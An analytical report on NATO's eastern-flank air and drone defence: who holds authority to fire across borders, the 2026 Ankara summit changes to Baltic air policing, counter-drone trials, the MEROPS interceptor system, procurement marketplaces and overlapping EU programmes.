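NATO's own aircraft are mainly unarmed radar planes and surveillance drones, so nearly everything that could shoot at an intruder belongs to a member state. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no fighter jets, so other allies take turns guarding their skies. In August 2026 Turkey began a four-month turn at Ämari air base in Estonia with five F-16s, according to the Estonian Defence Ministry's *Pevkur at meeting with Portuguese Defence Minister Melo* (2026).

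ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026) reports that European allies and Canada have made many more units available to NATO, and that NATO officials think almost 90% of the air defence gap left by the United States has been filled. But a government that lends a unit can still limit what that unit does.

These limits are called national caveats. A caveat might stop a jet from firing over a city, or a rocket battery from firing into Russia. In Afghanistan, allied governments attached dozens of caveats to the troops they put under NATO command, according to DroneXL (2026), and defence officials complained that this made command "unnecessarily complicated". But without caveats, some governments might not send any forces.

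In peacetime, each state controls its own airspace and decides what anyone may shoot down there, so a French pilot firing over Latvia has to follow both French and Latvian rules.

### Firing across a border

Gent told C4ISRNET that sensors along the eastern flank should "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries". The data backbone could carry the target's position, but someone would still have to permit the shot. Suppose a Latvian radar finds a drone over Latvia, and the nearest weapon is a missile launcher in Lithuania that belongs to the Lithuanian army. NATO hasn't published a list of the permissions this would take, but the general rules suggest something like this:

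| Permission | Who could give it in peacetime | Who could give it after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| To send the radar data to Lithuania | Latvia, through a standing agreement | Latvia, probably with fewer restrictions |
| To treat the drone as hostile | A national commander or NATO's air operations centre | The same officers, under wartime rules |
| To use the launcher | Lithuania, unless it has already delegated this to NATO | NATO's commander, if Lithuania has handed over the launcher, within any caveats |
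| To fire into Latvian airspace | Latvia, which also has to keep civil aircraft clear | Latvia, most likely in advance |
| To hit the drone's launch site in Russia | Governments, and only in self-defence | Governments, which could then delegate it to commanders |

Latvia and Lithuania could settle the first four in advance. They could agree, for instance, that a Lithuanian launcher may hit any hostile drone within 30 kilometres of the border when a Latvian commander asks. The officers would then only have to check that the drone met the conditions.

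Allies have already made a similar shot with a jet. On 19 May 2026, a Romanian F-16 based in Lithuania shot down a stray Ukrainian drone over Estonia, according to LRT's *NATO fighter jet stationed in Lithuania shoots down drone in Estonia* (2026). This supports Gent's idea somewhat, but the jet belonged to a NATO mission that had patrolled all three Baltic states since 2004. A Lithuanian launcher outside such a mission would need a new agreement.

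Deciding when to fire on ground targets is harder. If the Latvian radar found Russian tanks gathering on the far side of the border in peacetime, no officer could order a strike just because the network had good data on them. Once the tanks crossed, Latvia could defend itself immediately and ask Lithuania for help, and international law would let both countries fire without waiting for NATO.

All 32 governments in the North Atlantic Council would have to agree to a response by the whole alliance. Even then, Article 5, the treaty's mutual defence clause, leaves each ally to take "such action as it deems necessary". Some governments also have to consult their parliaments. The German government generally needs parliamentary approval for armed missions abroad, although it can ask afterwards in an emergency. Latvian and Lithuanian launchers could therefore be firing while another ally's battery,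 connected to the same network, waited for orders. This delay would be most dangerous in the small land grab Murray described.

### What Grynkewich proposed and what the Ankara summit decided

In March 2026 Grynkewich told the US Senate that NATO was rewriting its standing plan for air and missile defence, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Politico reported in June that he wanted to move air defences between countries and set their alert levels without each government's formal approval. The proposal would also add ballistic missile defences to the air policing missions on the eastern flank, according to DroneXL's summary of the Politico report.

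The powers to move a weapon and put it on alert do not include permission to fire it. With only those two powers, Grynkewich could send a Patriot battery to Vilnius and have its crew ready within minutes, but the country that owned it could still forbid the crew to fire.

In Ankara on 7–8 July, NATO leaders addressed permission to fire, at least for the Baltic states. They updated the air and missile defence plan and turned Baltic Air Policing into an air defence mission, according to the Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna in Ankara* (2026). Under the policing mission, pilots had mostly identified and escorted intruders and could use force only as a last resort.

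Under the new arrangement, Grynkewich holds the authority to fire and delegates it to the pilot through NATO's air operations centre in Uedem, Germany, according to Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*. European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026) reported that commanders no longer need political consultations before shooting down a drone. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said that once a pilot has identified a threat and checked the risk to people below, "there are no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button". National caveats can still prevent a pilot from firing, and Pevkur declined to give details of the new powers.

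It is less clear what happened to the other parts of the June proposal. Lithuania's defence ministry said NATO could now send air defences more quickly to where they were needed, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026). That could mean Grynkewich got the power to move them. Estonia's foreign ministry promised "a higher level of readiness", but didn't say who would set it.

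The new mission began on 1 August, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Turkish Air Force took over the NATO Baltic air defence mission*. On 15 September, Italian jets shot down a drone, probably Russian, over the Kaišiadorys district in central Lithuania. Altman (2026) reported the same day in *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense* that work to implement the wider plan was under way.

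The drone over Kaišiadorys is weak evidence that the new rules mattered, because NATO jets had already shot down two drones under the old ones. A French Rafale shot down the second over Latvia on 8 June, after a decision that Latvia's defence minister attributed to NATO command. In November, NATO jets failed twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania, which suggests that hitting a drone can now be harder than getting permission to fire.

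### What the border states allow in peacetime

In Poland, a military officer decides whether to fire. When drones flew into the country in September 2025, the operational commander of the armed forces decided to use weapons, according to the Polish Ministry of National Defence. The commander and an F-16 pilot also had authority to fire at the Russian cruise missile that entered Poland in July 2026. The defence minister told parliament that they held fire because the missile wasn't heading for a populated area (Polskie Radio, *Polish defence minister rejects criticism over Russian missile incursion*, 2026).

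Poland loosened its rules further on 1 October 2026. Until then, a pilot normally had to see an aircraft before shooting it down, to avoid hitting an airliner or an allied jet. Now the pilot or the operational commander can rely on other evidence, such as radar data, entry into a closed zone or a warning from Ukraine. According to the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform (2026), deputy defence minister Cezary Tomczyk said that countries usually keep this power for a war or state of emergency. Ostro (2026), citing BILD, reported that one suspicious sign, such as a missing transponder signal, is not enough to justify shooting an aircraft down.

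When Poland announced the change, it didn't say whether the rule covered crewed aircraft or jets under NATO command (Großwald, *Signal No. 155 · Poland to allow shoot-downs without seeing the target*, 2026). If the rule covers only jets under Polish command, a Dutch pilot flying beside a Polish one might still have to get close enough to see the drone before firing.

The main danger is to civil aircraft. The Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, forbids states to use weapons against them in flight. Poland reduces the risk by restricting low-altitude flights along its borders with Belarus and Ukraine. By day, most crewed aircraft there need a flight plan, a working transponder and radio contact with air traffic control, according to Defence Blog's *Poland shuts low-altitude airspace on Ukraine and Belarus borders*. These rules make an intruder easier to pick out, but a lost private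 pilot with a broken transponder could still show two suspicious signs at once.

Polish forces have less freedom abroad. A 2022 law required them to get consent from NATO, the EU and the host country before operating there, according to Novinite's *Poland Plans Law Change to Shoot Down Russian Drones*. In 2025 the defence ministry proposed removing these conditions so that Poland could act faster against drones coming from Ukraine or Belarus. Conditions like these would seriously hinder a kill web, because a Polish launcher might have to wait for three approvals before helping a neighbour.

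Lithuania had to change its laws to give its army similar freedom at home. Previously, the army could shoot down a drone only if it was armed or posed an imminent threat, according to NTD's *Lithuania Gives Army Green Light to Shoot Down Drones That Violate Airspace*. That is hard to judge for a small aircraft at night. After two Russian Gerbera drones entered the country, one reportedly carrying explosives, parliament widened the army's powers on 23 September 2025, especially in restricted zones. All members present voted in favour, according to Euromaidan Press' *Lithuanian military granted new powers against drones* (2025).

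The defence minister, Dovilė Šakalienė, said that Lithuania could now "react at the speed of lightning". But LRT reported that by 27 May 2026 nobody had shot down any of the drones that had entered Lithuanian airspace, including two the week before. The law had removed one obstacle, but the army still had to find the drones and have a weapon close enough to use.

Estonia depends on allied jets, so its peacetime practice has largely followed NATO's. In September 2025, three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent 12 minutes in its airspace, and allied pilots escorted them away. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said their course and weapons showed no acute threat, according to Naval Technology. NATO officials told RFE/RL (2025) that it is much easier to get clearance to fire at a drone than at a piloted jet.

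Romania passed a law in 2025 letting its forces shoot down drones that enter illegally. On 29 May 2026 a Russian Geran-2 drone still got through and hit an apartment block in Galați, a city near the Ukrainian border. The strike hurt two residents, the first people injured by such an incursion on allied territory, according to DroneXL.

Falling debris complicates all these rules. If a jet hits a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour at a height of 1,000 metres, the wreckage could land up to about 700 metres farther on, perhaps with a live warhead. Over a city, shooting could do more harm than letting the drone fly on to open country, but if the drone is heading for a hospital, waiting could be the greater risk. Grynkewich has said that commanders consider what is underneath a drone and what it threatens. Near a border, the wreckage could also fall in the neighbouring country, so two governments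 might need to agree on the shot even when the weapon and the drone are both in one country.

### Whether to give permission in advance

The main argument for giving permission in advance is that there may be no time to ask for it. The drone that hit Galați had been in Romanian airspace for about four minutes, long enough to fly 12 kilometres at 180 kilometres an hour. If identifying it took two minutes and an interceptor needed two more to reach it, there would be no time left to ask a minister for permission. Russia could also plan an attack around a known delay.

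Permission to fire wouldn't have saved the apartment block on its own, because a crew with a suitable weapon also had to be close by. Großwald called the rule change the only capability from the Ankara summit that NATO received instantly, since nothing had to be manufactured. The rules did change instantly, but a pilot with full authority to fire still needs fuel to stop a drone.

The case for national control is that a shot could start a war, and governments have to answer to their voters for that. Großwald noted that NATO's military command would now be responsible for a misidentification over Vilnius. Lithuanians couldn't vote Grynkewich out over such a mistake, as they could their own government.

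Grynkewich's American nationality could also matter, because some allies doubt how far Washington would go to defend them. YAC News' *Trump leaves Poland to confront Russian threats* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump had left the interception of Russian missiles to Poland. An American president who wanted to avoid a clash could press the general not to fire. This is a good reason for countries to keep the right to use their own weapons over their own territory, as Poland does, but a weaker reason to make NATO's pilots call several capitals before firing.

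The danger of escalation also depends heavily on the target. Shooting down a stray drone is unlikely to provoke anyone, but shooting down a crewed jet might. In November 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber that it said had been in its airspace for 17 seconds. Russia said the plane never entered Turkey. The pilot was killed, and Moscow imposed economic sanctions but did not attack Turkey. Supporters of firm rules can point out that no war followed. A cautious government could reply that 17 seconds was too short to find out what the crew intended, and that Russia might respond differently next time.

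Tusk made a similar distinction in September 2025, saying that Poland would shoot down threatening objects over its territory "without hesitation" but act with more restraint in unclear cases, such as incidents outside its territory, according to Meduza's *Polish prime minister vows to shoot down any objects* (2025). This distinction seems sensible because commanders need advance permission to fire on drones over allied land, while governments can reasonably reserve decisions about crewed aircraft and targets inside Russia.

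EFDI's rocket launchers are supposed to hit an invading army on the first day, but the Ankara decision covers only threats from the air. Governments could also give advance permission to fire on tanks that have crossed the border, within a marked area and for a limited time. This rule would not threaten anyone who stayed in Russia, and it would let a Lithuanian battery help Latvia before all 32 governments had finished meeting.

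## What has been tested, used and bought

Besides permission to fire, crews need suitable weapons, which armies can take many years to buy. Traditionally, armies write detailed requirements and sign a contract long before ordinary soldiers use the product. EFDI's planners want soldiers to try the equipment first. At the US Army's Accelerated Capability Events, companies bring systems of one type, such as ground robots or drones, to an army training area. Soldiers use them, and the army quickly moves the best ones into procurement, Rosenberg told Manea. NATO's Task Force X works in much the same way.

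Project Flytrap is a US Army series of counter-drone trials. At Flytrap 4.5, held in Germany in November 2025, 11 finalists tested sensors, software and devices for stopping drones, according to Kyiv Post's *US Army Touts Rapid Drone-Defense Innovation in Europe, Eyes NATO Rollout*. The army picked four companies for further work, and they left equipment with American troops for a longer evaluation. Colonel Christopher Hill, who directs a US Army office that looks for new technology, said that having engineers and soldiers work side by side had cut the time needed to integrate equipment from months to days. Companies that win a trial may still have to wait for large orders, because project managers hold the money for those. Hill's office is trying to connect the trials with these managers.

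The army is in a hurry because drone technology goes out of date quickly. Brigadier General Curtis King, then commander of the US Army's air defence command in Europe, said it takes 21 to 30 days for one side to counter the other's new technology. NATO's Layered Counter-UAS Initiative (UAS is the military term for drones) finds, tests and connects equipment in three-month cycles, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Layered Counter-UAS Initiative*. That is fast for NATO, but at the pace King described, Russia could adapt its drones three or four times in one cycle.

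### The trials so far

Task Force X ran its first pilot for EFDI in Lithuania in September 2025. Gent told C4ISRNET that German troops used ground robots and counter-drone equipment. The next test, in Finland in December, focused on connectivity. Gent gave no results for either test.

Flytrap 4.5 took place between these two tests, at the Putlos training area on Germany's Baltic coast. An air defence sergeant successfully engaged a drone there on 19 November, according to a photo caption in Watkins' article. One hit is very weak evidence of how good a weapon is. Even if a system hit nine drones out of ten, its real success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Ninety hits out of a hundred would narrow that to about 82% to 95%. Armies have good reason to keep such figures secret, because Russia could use them to find weak spots, but secrecy also makes it easy to present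 a busy programme of trials as a successful one.

Project Bullfrog, led by the US Army's 52nd Air Defense Artillery Brigade, tests interceptors at an earlier stage. On 4 February 2026, at an undisclosed place in Europe, troops and companies launched an interceptor called IonStrike from a rack of several launchers. The users gave feedback on its performance and how well it worked with the army's existing fire-control systems. On 26 March the brigade and the manufacturer Cambridge Aerospace tested another interceptor, Skyhammer. They checked only its basic flight control, so the test doesn't show whether it can hit a drone in bad weather or under jamming. Watkins' article has no measured results for either interceptor.

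The Layered Counter-UAS Initiative is a much larger effort. Allied Command Transformation, the NATO headquarters in Virginia that develops new capabilities, held the first event in April 2026 at Capu Midia, a Romanian range on the Black Sea. About 250 people from Romania's armed forces and defence agencies and 250 from industry brought together about 215 systems, including radars, microphones, jammers and interceptors, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Experimentation to Capability* (2026). Participants from 21 allied countries defended against target drones, some of which flew over the sea in patterns that imitated a swarm. Ukrainian experts helped make the attacks realistic.

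"Layered" means that a drone must get past several kinds of defence. If jammers stop 70 of 100 drones and interceptors hit 70% of the remaining 30, nine get through. But if the drones follow stored routes that jamming doesn't affect, and interceptors still hit 70%, 30 get through. Testing the layers together is therefore much more useful than testing each one alone. The headquarters reported at least one successful interception in Romania, but not what share of the drones the defenders stopped.

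In May, Latvia's Mechanized Infantry Brigade tried out ground robots during the Crystal Arrow exercise at the Sēlija training area, as part of the operational testing for EFDI. NATO officers again described the activity but gave no measurements. C4ISRNET disclosed that NATO paid for the travel and accommodation of the journalists who attended. The same month, soldiers from V Corps and allied armies tested counter-drone equipment at Pabradė, Lithuania, in another round of Project Flytrap, Defence Industry Europe reported.

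The second event of the Layered Counter-UAS Initiative, at Oulu in Finland in June, tried to connect counter-drone teams at several locations. Real electronic interference affected the area, and the organisers used it as part of the test, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Advances Counter-UAS Integration Through LCI-X Crucible 2-26 in Finland* (2026). This is a good way to test whether a link survives jamming, but the headquarters gave no figures for lost connections or delays. It called the companies' growing willingness to make their products work together one of the most encouraging outcomes, which is useful but fairly modest progress.

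The most ambitious trials took place over two weeks in October at the Ādaži and Sēlija training areas in Latvia. Allied Command Transformation combined its experiments on data networks, targeting and counter-drone defence. Lieutenant General Marcus Annibale, a deputy chief of staff at the command, called them "one operational chain to sense, connect, understand, decide, and act" (Cazalet, 2026, *Destroying 9 million drones a year*). A hydrogen-powered airship monitored the range and relayed data for the troops. NATO also invited venture capitalists so that start-ups could seek funding during the trials rather than afterwards.

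Annibale said the targeting part creates a shared picture "across nations and systems". That is close to the cross-border test that Gent had told Janes he hoped to hold by the end of the year, but Annibale didn't say that a sensor in one country had triggered a weapon in another.

One of Cazalet's photographs, taken through a thermal camera, shows a target built to resemble a Shahed after an interceptor had reached it. The damaged aircraft was still gliding a long way as it lost height, which would do harm over a town, though not over a training area.

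On 12 November the US Army launched drones from a ground robot at Grafenwöhr in Germany, and they struck a target "autonomously", according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026). It is unclear whether the software or a soldier chose the target. The army wanted to know whether using drones and ground robots together could keep soldiers farther from danger and strike at lower cost.

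American units in Germany have also trained against Ukrainian soldiers, Rosenberg told Manea, and in some exercises the Ukrainians joined the American side so that planners could see what Ukrainian methods added. This may be a harder test than most of the equipment trials, because an experienced opponent looks for weaknesses and changes tactics during the exercise, while the operator of a target drone follows instructions.

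### MEROPS, from Poland to the Middle East

MEROPS has gone further than any of the systems in these trials. It is a mobile American system that finds drones with radar and cameras and sends up small interceptor drones to destroy them. Ukrainian forces used it before the US Army brought it to NATO's eastern flank in response to the Russian drone and balloon incursions of autumn 2025. Rosenberg said several systems were deployed in countries including Poland and Romania.

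American, Polish and Romanian soldiers trained on MEROPS in Poland that November, Kyiv Post reported. Watkins describes a 20-day course at Lipa in the same month, almost certainly the same training. Most of the 20 students had never worked with military drones, and the course ended with a live firing that destroyed a jet-powered drone. Twenty days is a short time to learn to use a weapon that has to find and hit a moving aircraft, although a planned demonstration is easier than stopping 20 drones at once at night.

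King said MEROPS costs about a tenth as much as the Shaheds it is meant to stop. He probably meant a single interceptor, since the whole system includes a radar. Estimates of a Shahed's price vary widely, but if one costs $50,000, an interceptor would cost about $5,000. Even if MEROPS needed three interceptors for each Shahed, they would cost about $15,000. By comparison, sending up two fighter jets typically costs more than €85,000 (about $100,000) before they fire a missile, according to Euronews (2026).

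This comparison leaves out the radar, the crew and the many teams needed to cover a long border. Two jets can reach a drone hundreds of kilometres from their base, but a MEROPS team must already be fairly close to it. MEROPS is therefore a cheap way to protect a known route or an airport, and jets remain useful against drones that get past it.

When the United States began Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran, American forces in the Middle East needed better protection against drones. The army sent MEROPS there within days. Rosenberg told Manea that the army could do this because troops in Europe had already been experimenting with the system, and presented the deployment as proof that EFDI produces weapons other commands can use.

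It is harder to tell how well MEROPS worked. Rosenberg reported "encouraging results in our experiments" in Europe and said the system helped to protect American assets in the Middle East, but he didn't say how many interceptions it made in either region. The fast deployment is good evidence that commanders trusted MEROPS enough to rely on it in a war. It also suggests a risk for Europe, because if a system suits every theatre, Washington may want it elsewhere during a crisis. Rosenberg didn't say whether any of the deployed equipment came from the eastern flank.

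### Drone Edge and the two marketplaces

Neither NATO nor the US Army appears to have published a budget for EFDI. The more than $40 billion over five years that news stories tend to mention alongside it is for Drone Edge, the initiative that Rutte launched in Ankara in July. The NATO declaration limits that money to counter-drone capabilities, so it doesn't cover the attack drones, mines and rocket launchers that EFDI would need against an invading army.

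The pledge comes to about $8 billion a year, or an average of $250 million for each of the 32 allies. The declaration doesn't separate new money from spending the allies had already planned. It also doesn't reserve any of the money for the eastern border, so a jammer at a Portuguese airport could count toward the pledge as much as a radar in Latvia.

Sweden ordered a mobile counter-drone system from Saab in 2026 for about $273 million, with deliveries in 2027 and 2028, and Latvia has a €10 million research programme jointly funded by government and industry, according to Defence IQ. Estonia's planned sensors and electronic warfare equipment would cost about €1.7 million per kilometre of border. At that price, equipping 3,500 kilometres would cost roughly €6 billion. Drone Edge is large enough to pay for that, but only if governments choose to spend the money on the border.

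Allies also promised to train five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027, but NATO hasn't given a starting number, so the promise is hard to check. The course at Lipa suggests that training could expand quickly, because its students were training as instructors. If each of the 20 graduates trained 20 people, and each of those trained 20 more, that last group would have 8,000 operators. The armies would probably run short of drones and training areas before reaching that number. NATO is also expanding its own training. Rutte said NATO's procurement agency had contracts worth hundreds of millions of euros to buy surveillance drones for allies.

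On 5 November 2026, NATO opened the counter-drone marketplace promised in Drone Edge (NATO, 2026). It offers 16 systems from five companies: Alta Ares, Axon, Northrop Grumman, OSL UK and Quantum Systems. NATO's communications agency, NCIA, chose the systems, and allies can buy them without holding another tender, according to Großwald's *NATO Opens a Counter-Drone Marketplace* (2026). This could save months, because a government normally has to invite and compare bids before it signs a contract. It is unclear how much the agency relied on the trials in Romania and Finland when choosing the systems.

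The US Army is setting up a separate marketplace that begins with counter-drone equipment but could eventually include radars, tanks and helicopters. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll signed a letter of intent on 15 June 2026 with Denmark, France, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and the United Kingdom, Nordic Defence Sector reported. Driscoll compared the marketplace to commercially successful online platforms.

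Driscoll also connected this marketplace to EFDI. The army had reviewed about 100 systems in 30 days and found that equipment needed common digital interfaces to exchange data, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army signs counter-UAS letter of intent with NATO allies*. Driscoll wants to use EFDI to get companies to build to allied requirements from the start. That would help the data backbone more than any single purchase, since each incompatible radar needs its own translation software. But two marketplaces with different rules could lead companies to build to conflicting requirements, and only Poland and Lithuania are in both the American group and the eight countries where EFDI will start.

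### Whether factories are the main obstacle

Rosenberg told Manea that the problem is "primarily an industrial-capacity challenge". He listed other gaps, such as resistance to jamming, but considered them solvable. He is more worried that the wars in Ukraine and Iran have used up munitions faster than Western factories can replace them.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose Russia sent 500 drones a night against the eastern flank and NATO fired two interceptors at each. NATO would need 1,000 interceptors a night, or 30,000 a month. At $5,000 each, these would cost $150 million a month, or $1.8 billion a year, less than a quarter of the money promised under Drone Edge. Allies could afford the interceptors if factories could make 30,000 a month.

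Most factories are far from the border, which makes the shortage worse because deliveries could take too long in a crisis. The US Army's 21st Theater Sustainment Command, which supplies American troops in Europe, is considering small factories and 3D printers close to the front. A workshop in eastern Poland could replace a broken part within a day, but it would be within easy reach of Russian missiles. Rosenberg acknowledged that nobody has yet worked out how to make parts near the front safely.

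Other officers put more of the blame on the armed forces themselves. David and Van Wagenen (2026), in *How NATO’s Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative is turning rhetoric into real capability*, argue that peacetime armies reward officers who protect expensive old programmes and avoid risk, and that by the time a weapon is approved, the threat it was meant for has changed. They want the troops who will use the equipment to have much more say over what armies buy, and they praise EFDI as a real break with the old habits. David directs the Digital Lethality Branch at SHAPE and Van Wagenen was a senior operations officer there, so they know the bureaucracy well but are hardly neutral about the alliance's new projects.

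The two explanations are connected, because slow procurement keeps orders small, and a company won't build a factory for 30,000 interceptors a month if its only orders are for a few hundred. Ukraine raised its output from 5,000 drones in 2022 to an expected 5 million in 2026, which suggests that industry can grow quickly when a government keeps buying. But Ukraine did this under attack and accepted failures that a peacetime auditor might call waste.

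Giving soldiers more say has drawbacks too. A drone that impresses them during two weeks in May may fail in a Finnish winter or be unable to exchange data with a neighbouring country's radar. The slower checks exist partly to catch such problems.

Since stored interceptors can quickly become obsolete, governments could order smaller batches every few months and pay companies to keep spare production lines ready. Each interceptor would cost more in peacetime, but the newest ones would be up to date and output could rise quickly in a crisis. The marketplaces make repeat orders easier but don't fund idle production lines, so governments would have to budget for those.

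In February 2026 France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom announced a joint programme to make low-cost air defence systems and autonomous drones with Ukrainian expertise, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The five countries set up the programme separately from EFDI, but it could supply the cheap weapons EFDI needs.

### The EU's projects and the national defence lines

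EFDI is one of several programmes along the same border:

| Programme | Who leads it | Main purpose | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFDI | US Army Europe and Africa and LANDCOM | Connect allies' sensors and weapons to stop an invasion | First counter-drone capability in 2027 |
| European Drone Defence Initiative | EU member states | Detect and stop drones, and strike targets with them | First capability by the end of 2026, complete by the end of 2027 |
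| Eastern Flank Watch | EU member states | Combine air defence, electronic warfare, surveillance and maritime security | First capability in late 2026, complete by the end of 2028 |
| East Shield | Poland | Build barriers, surveillance and military transport routes | Under construction |
| Baltic Defence Line | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Delay an attack until reinforcements arrive | Under construction |

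The EU dates come from *Eastern Flank Watch and European Drone Wall* (Clapp, 2025), a European Parliament briefing published in October. They were targets, and governments still disagreed at the time about the projects' funding and scope. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states considered the projects urgent. France, Germany, Italy and Greece questioned the cost and feasibility and worried that Brussels would interfere in national defence.

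The European Drone Defence Initiative, which officials first called the European Drone Wall, overlaps most with EFDI. Both are supposed to connect many countries' sensors and effectors, and both draw on Ukraine's experience. The EU project also has civilian uses, such as border protection and disaster response, and the European Commission can help coordinate funding, which an American army headquarters can't. But NATO has commanders who could use the connected weapons in a war. It would make sense for the EU to help pay for radars and interceptors that meet the technical standards of EFDI's data backbone.

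Clapp also reports one expert's objection that the drone wall is largely symbolic and exists mainly to reassure worried people. The expert would rather spend the money on long-range weapons for Ukraine, to give Russia more to fear. The objection is weaker against EFDI, which includes long-range weapons and prepares for an invasion as well as stray drones, but it partly applies to EFDI's first stage, which deals only with drones.

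The national defence lines fit EFDI more easily because they do a different job. Their ditches and concrete obstacles, which don't need to exchange data, slow vehicles and force them onto a few routes, where drones and artillery can find and hit them more easily. Murray made this argument to C4ISRNET and recalled how hard it was for Soviet troops to drive the Germans out of the region's forests in 1944. The sensors in both lines and Poland's counter-drone systems could become part of the kill web if the countries connect them.

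Poland and the Baltic states want to coordinate the two lines so they can get EU money and buy equipment together through SAFE, an EU defence loan programme. Coordination should make a Polish radar more likely to work with a Lithuanian one. It also makes progress hard to measure, because the same radar could be announced under East Shield, Eastern Flank Watch, Drone Edge and EFDI, and so be counted four times.

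### What NATO has promised for 2027

LANDCOM aims to have an initial counter-drone capability under EFDI in 2027. Brigadier General François d'Eimar de Jabrun announced this on 3 December 2026 at the LANDEURO conference in Wiesbaden, according to Teige. He said the developers had reached a milestone for the common platform, which is supposed to let one country's equipment work with another's.

Lenta.ru's *НАТО запланировало развернуть «автономную зону» на границах России к 2027 году* (2026) reported that the first eight countries are Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria, and that NATO wants to extend the system to all 32 members later. It cited the same Defense News article by Adamowski that first gave the date. The group includes Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria, which border neither Russia nor Belarus, but not Norway, which borders Russia.

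The initial capability should let a country that detects a drone warn its neighbours, and let them all see it on a common picture. "Initial" usually means that some units can use a system while others are still waiting for it. De Jabrun gave no date for individual sites in Latvia, so the 2027 target could be met with a few connected radars and interceptor teams in each country, with long gaps between them, and as late as the end of December.

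Governments near the border are not waiting for NATO's plan. The day after the announcement, Latvia's prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, told the French foreign minister that his country needed stronger air defences.

The target does not include the uncrewed zone's attack drones, ground robots or long-range weapons, and NATO has announced no date for those. Lenta.ru went well beyond the target when it wrote in a headline that NATO would deploy an "autonomous zone" on Russia's borders by 2027.
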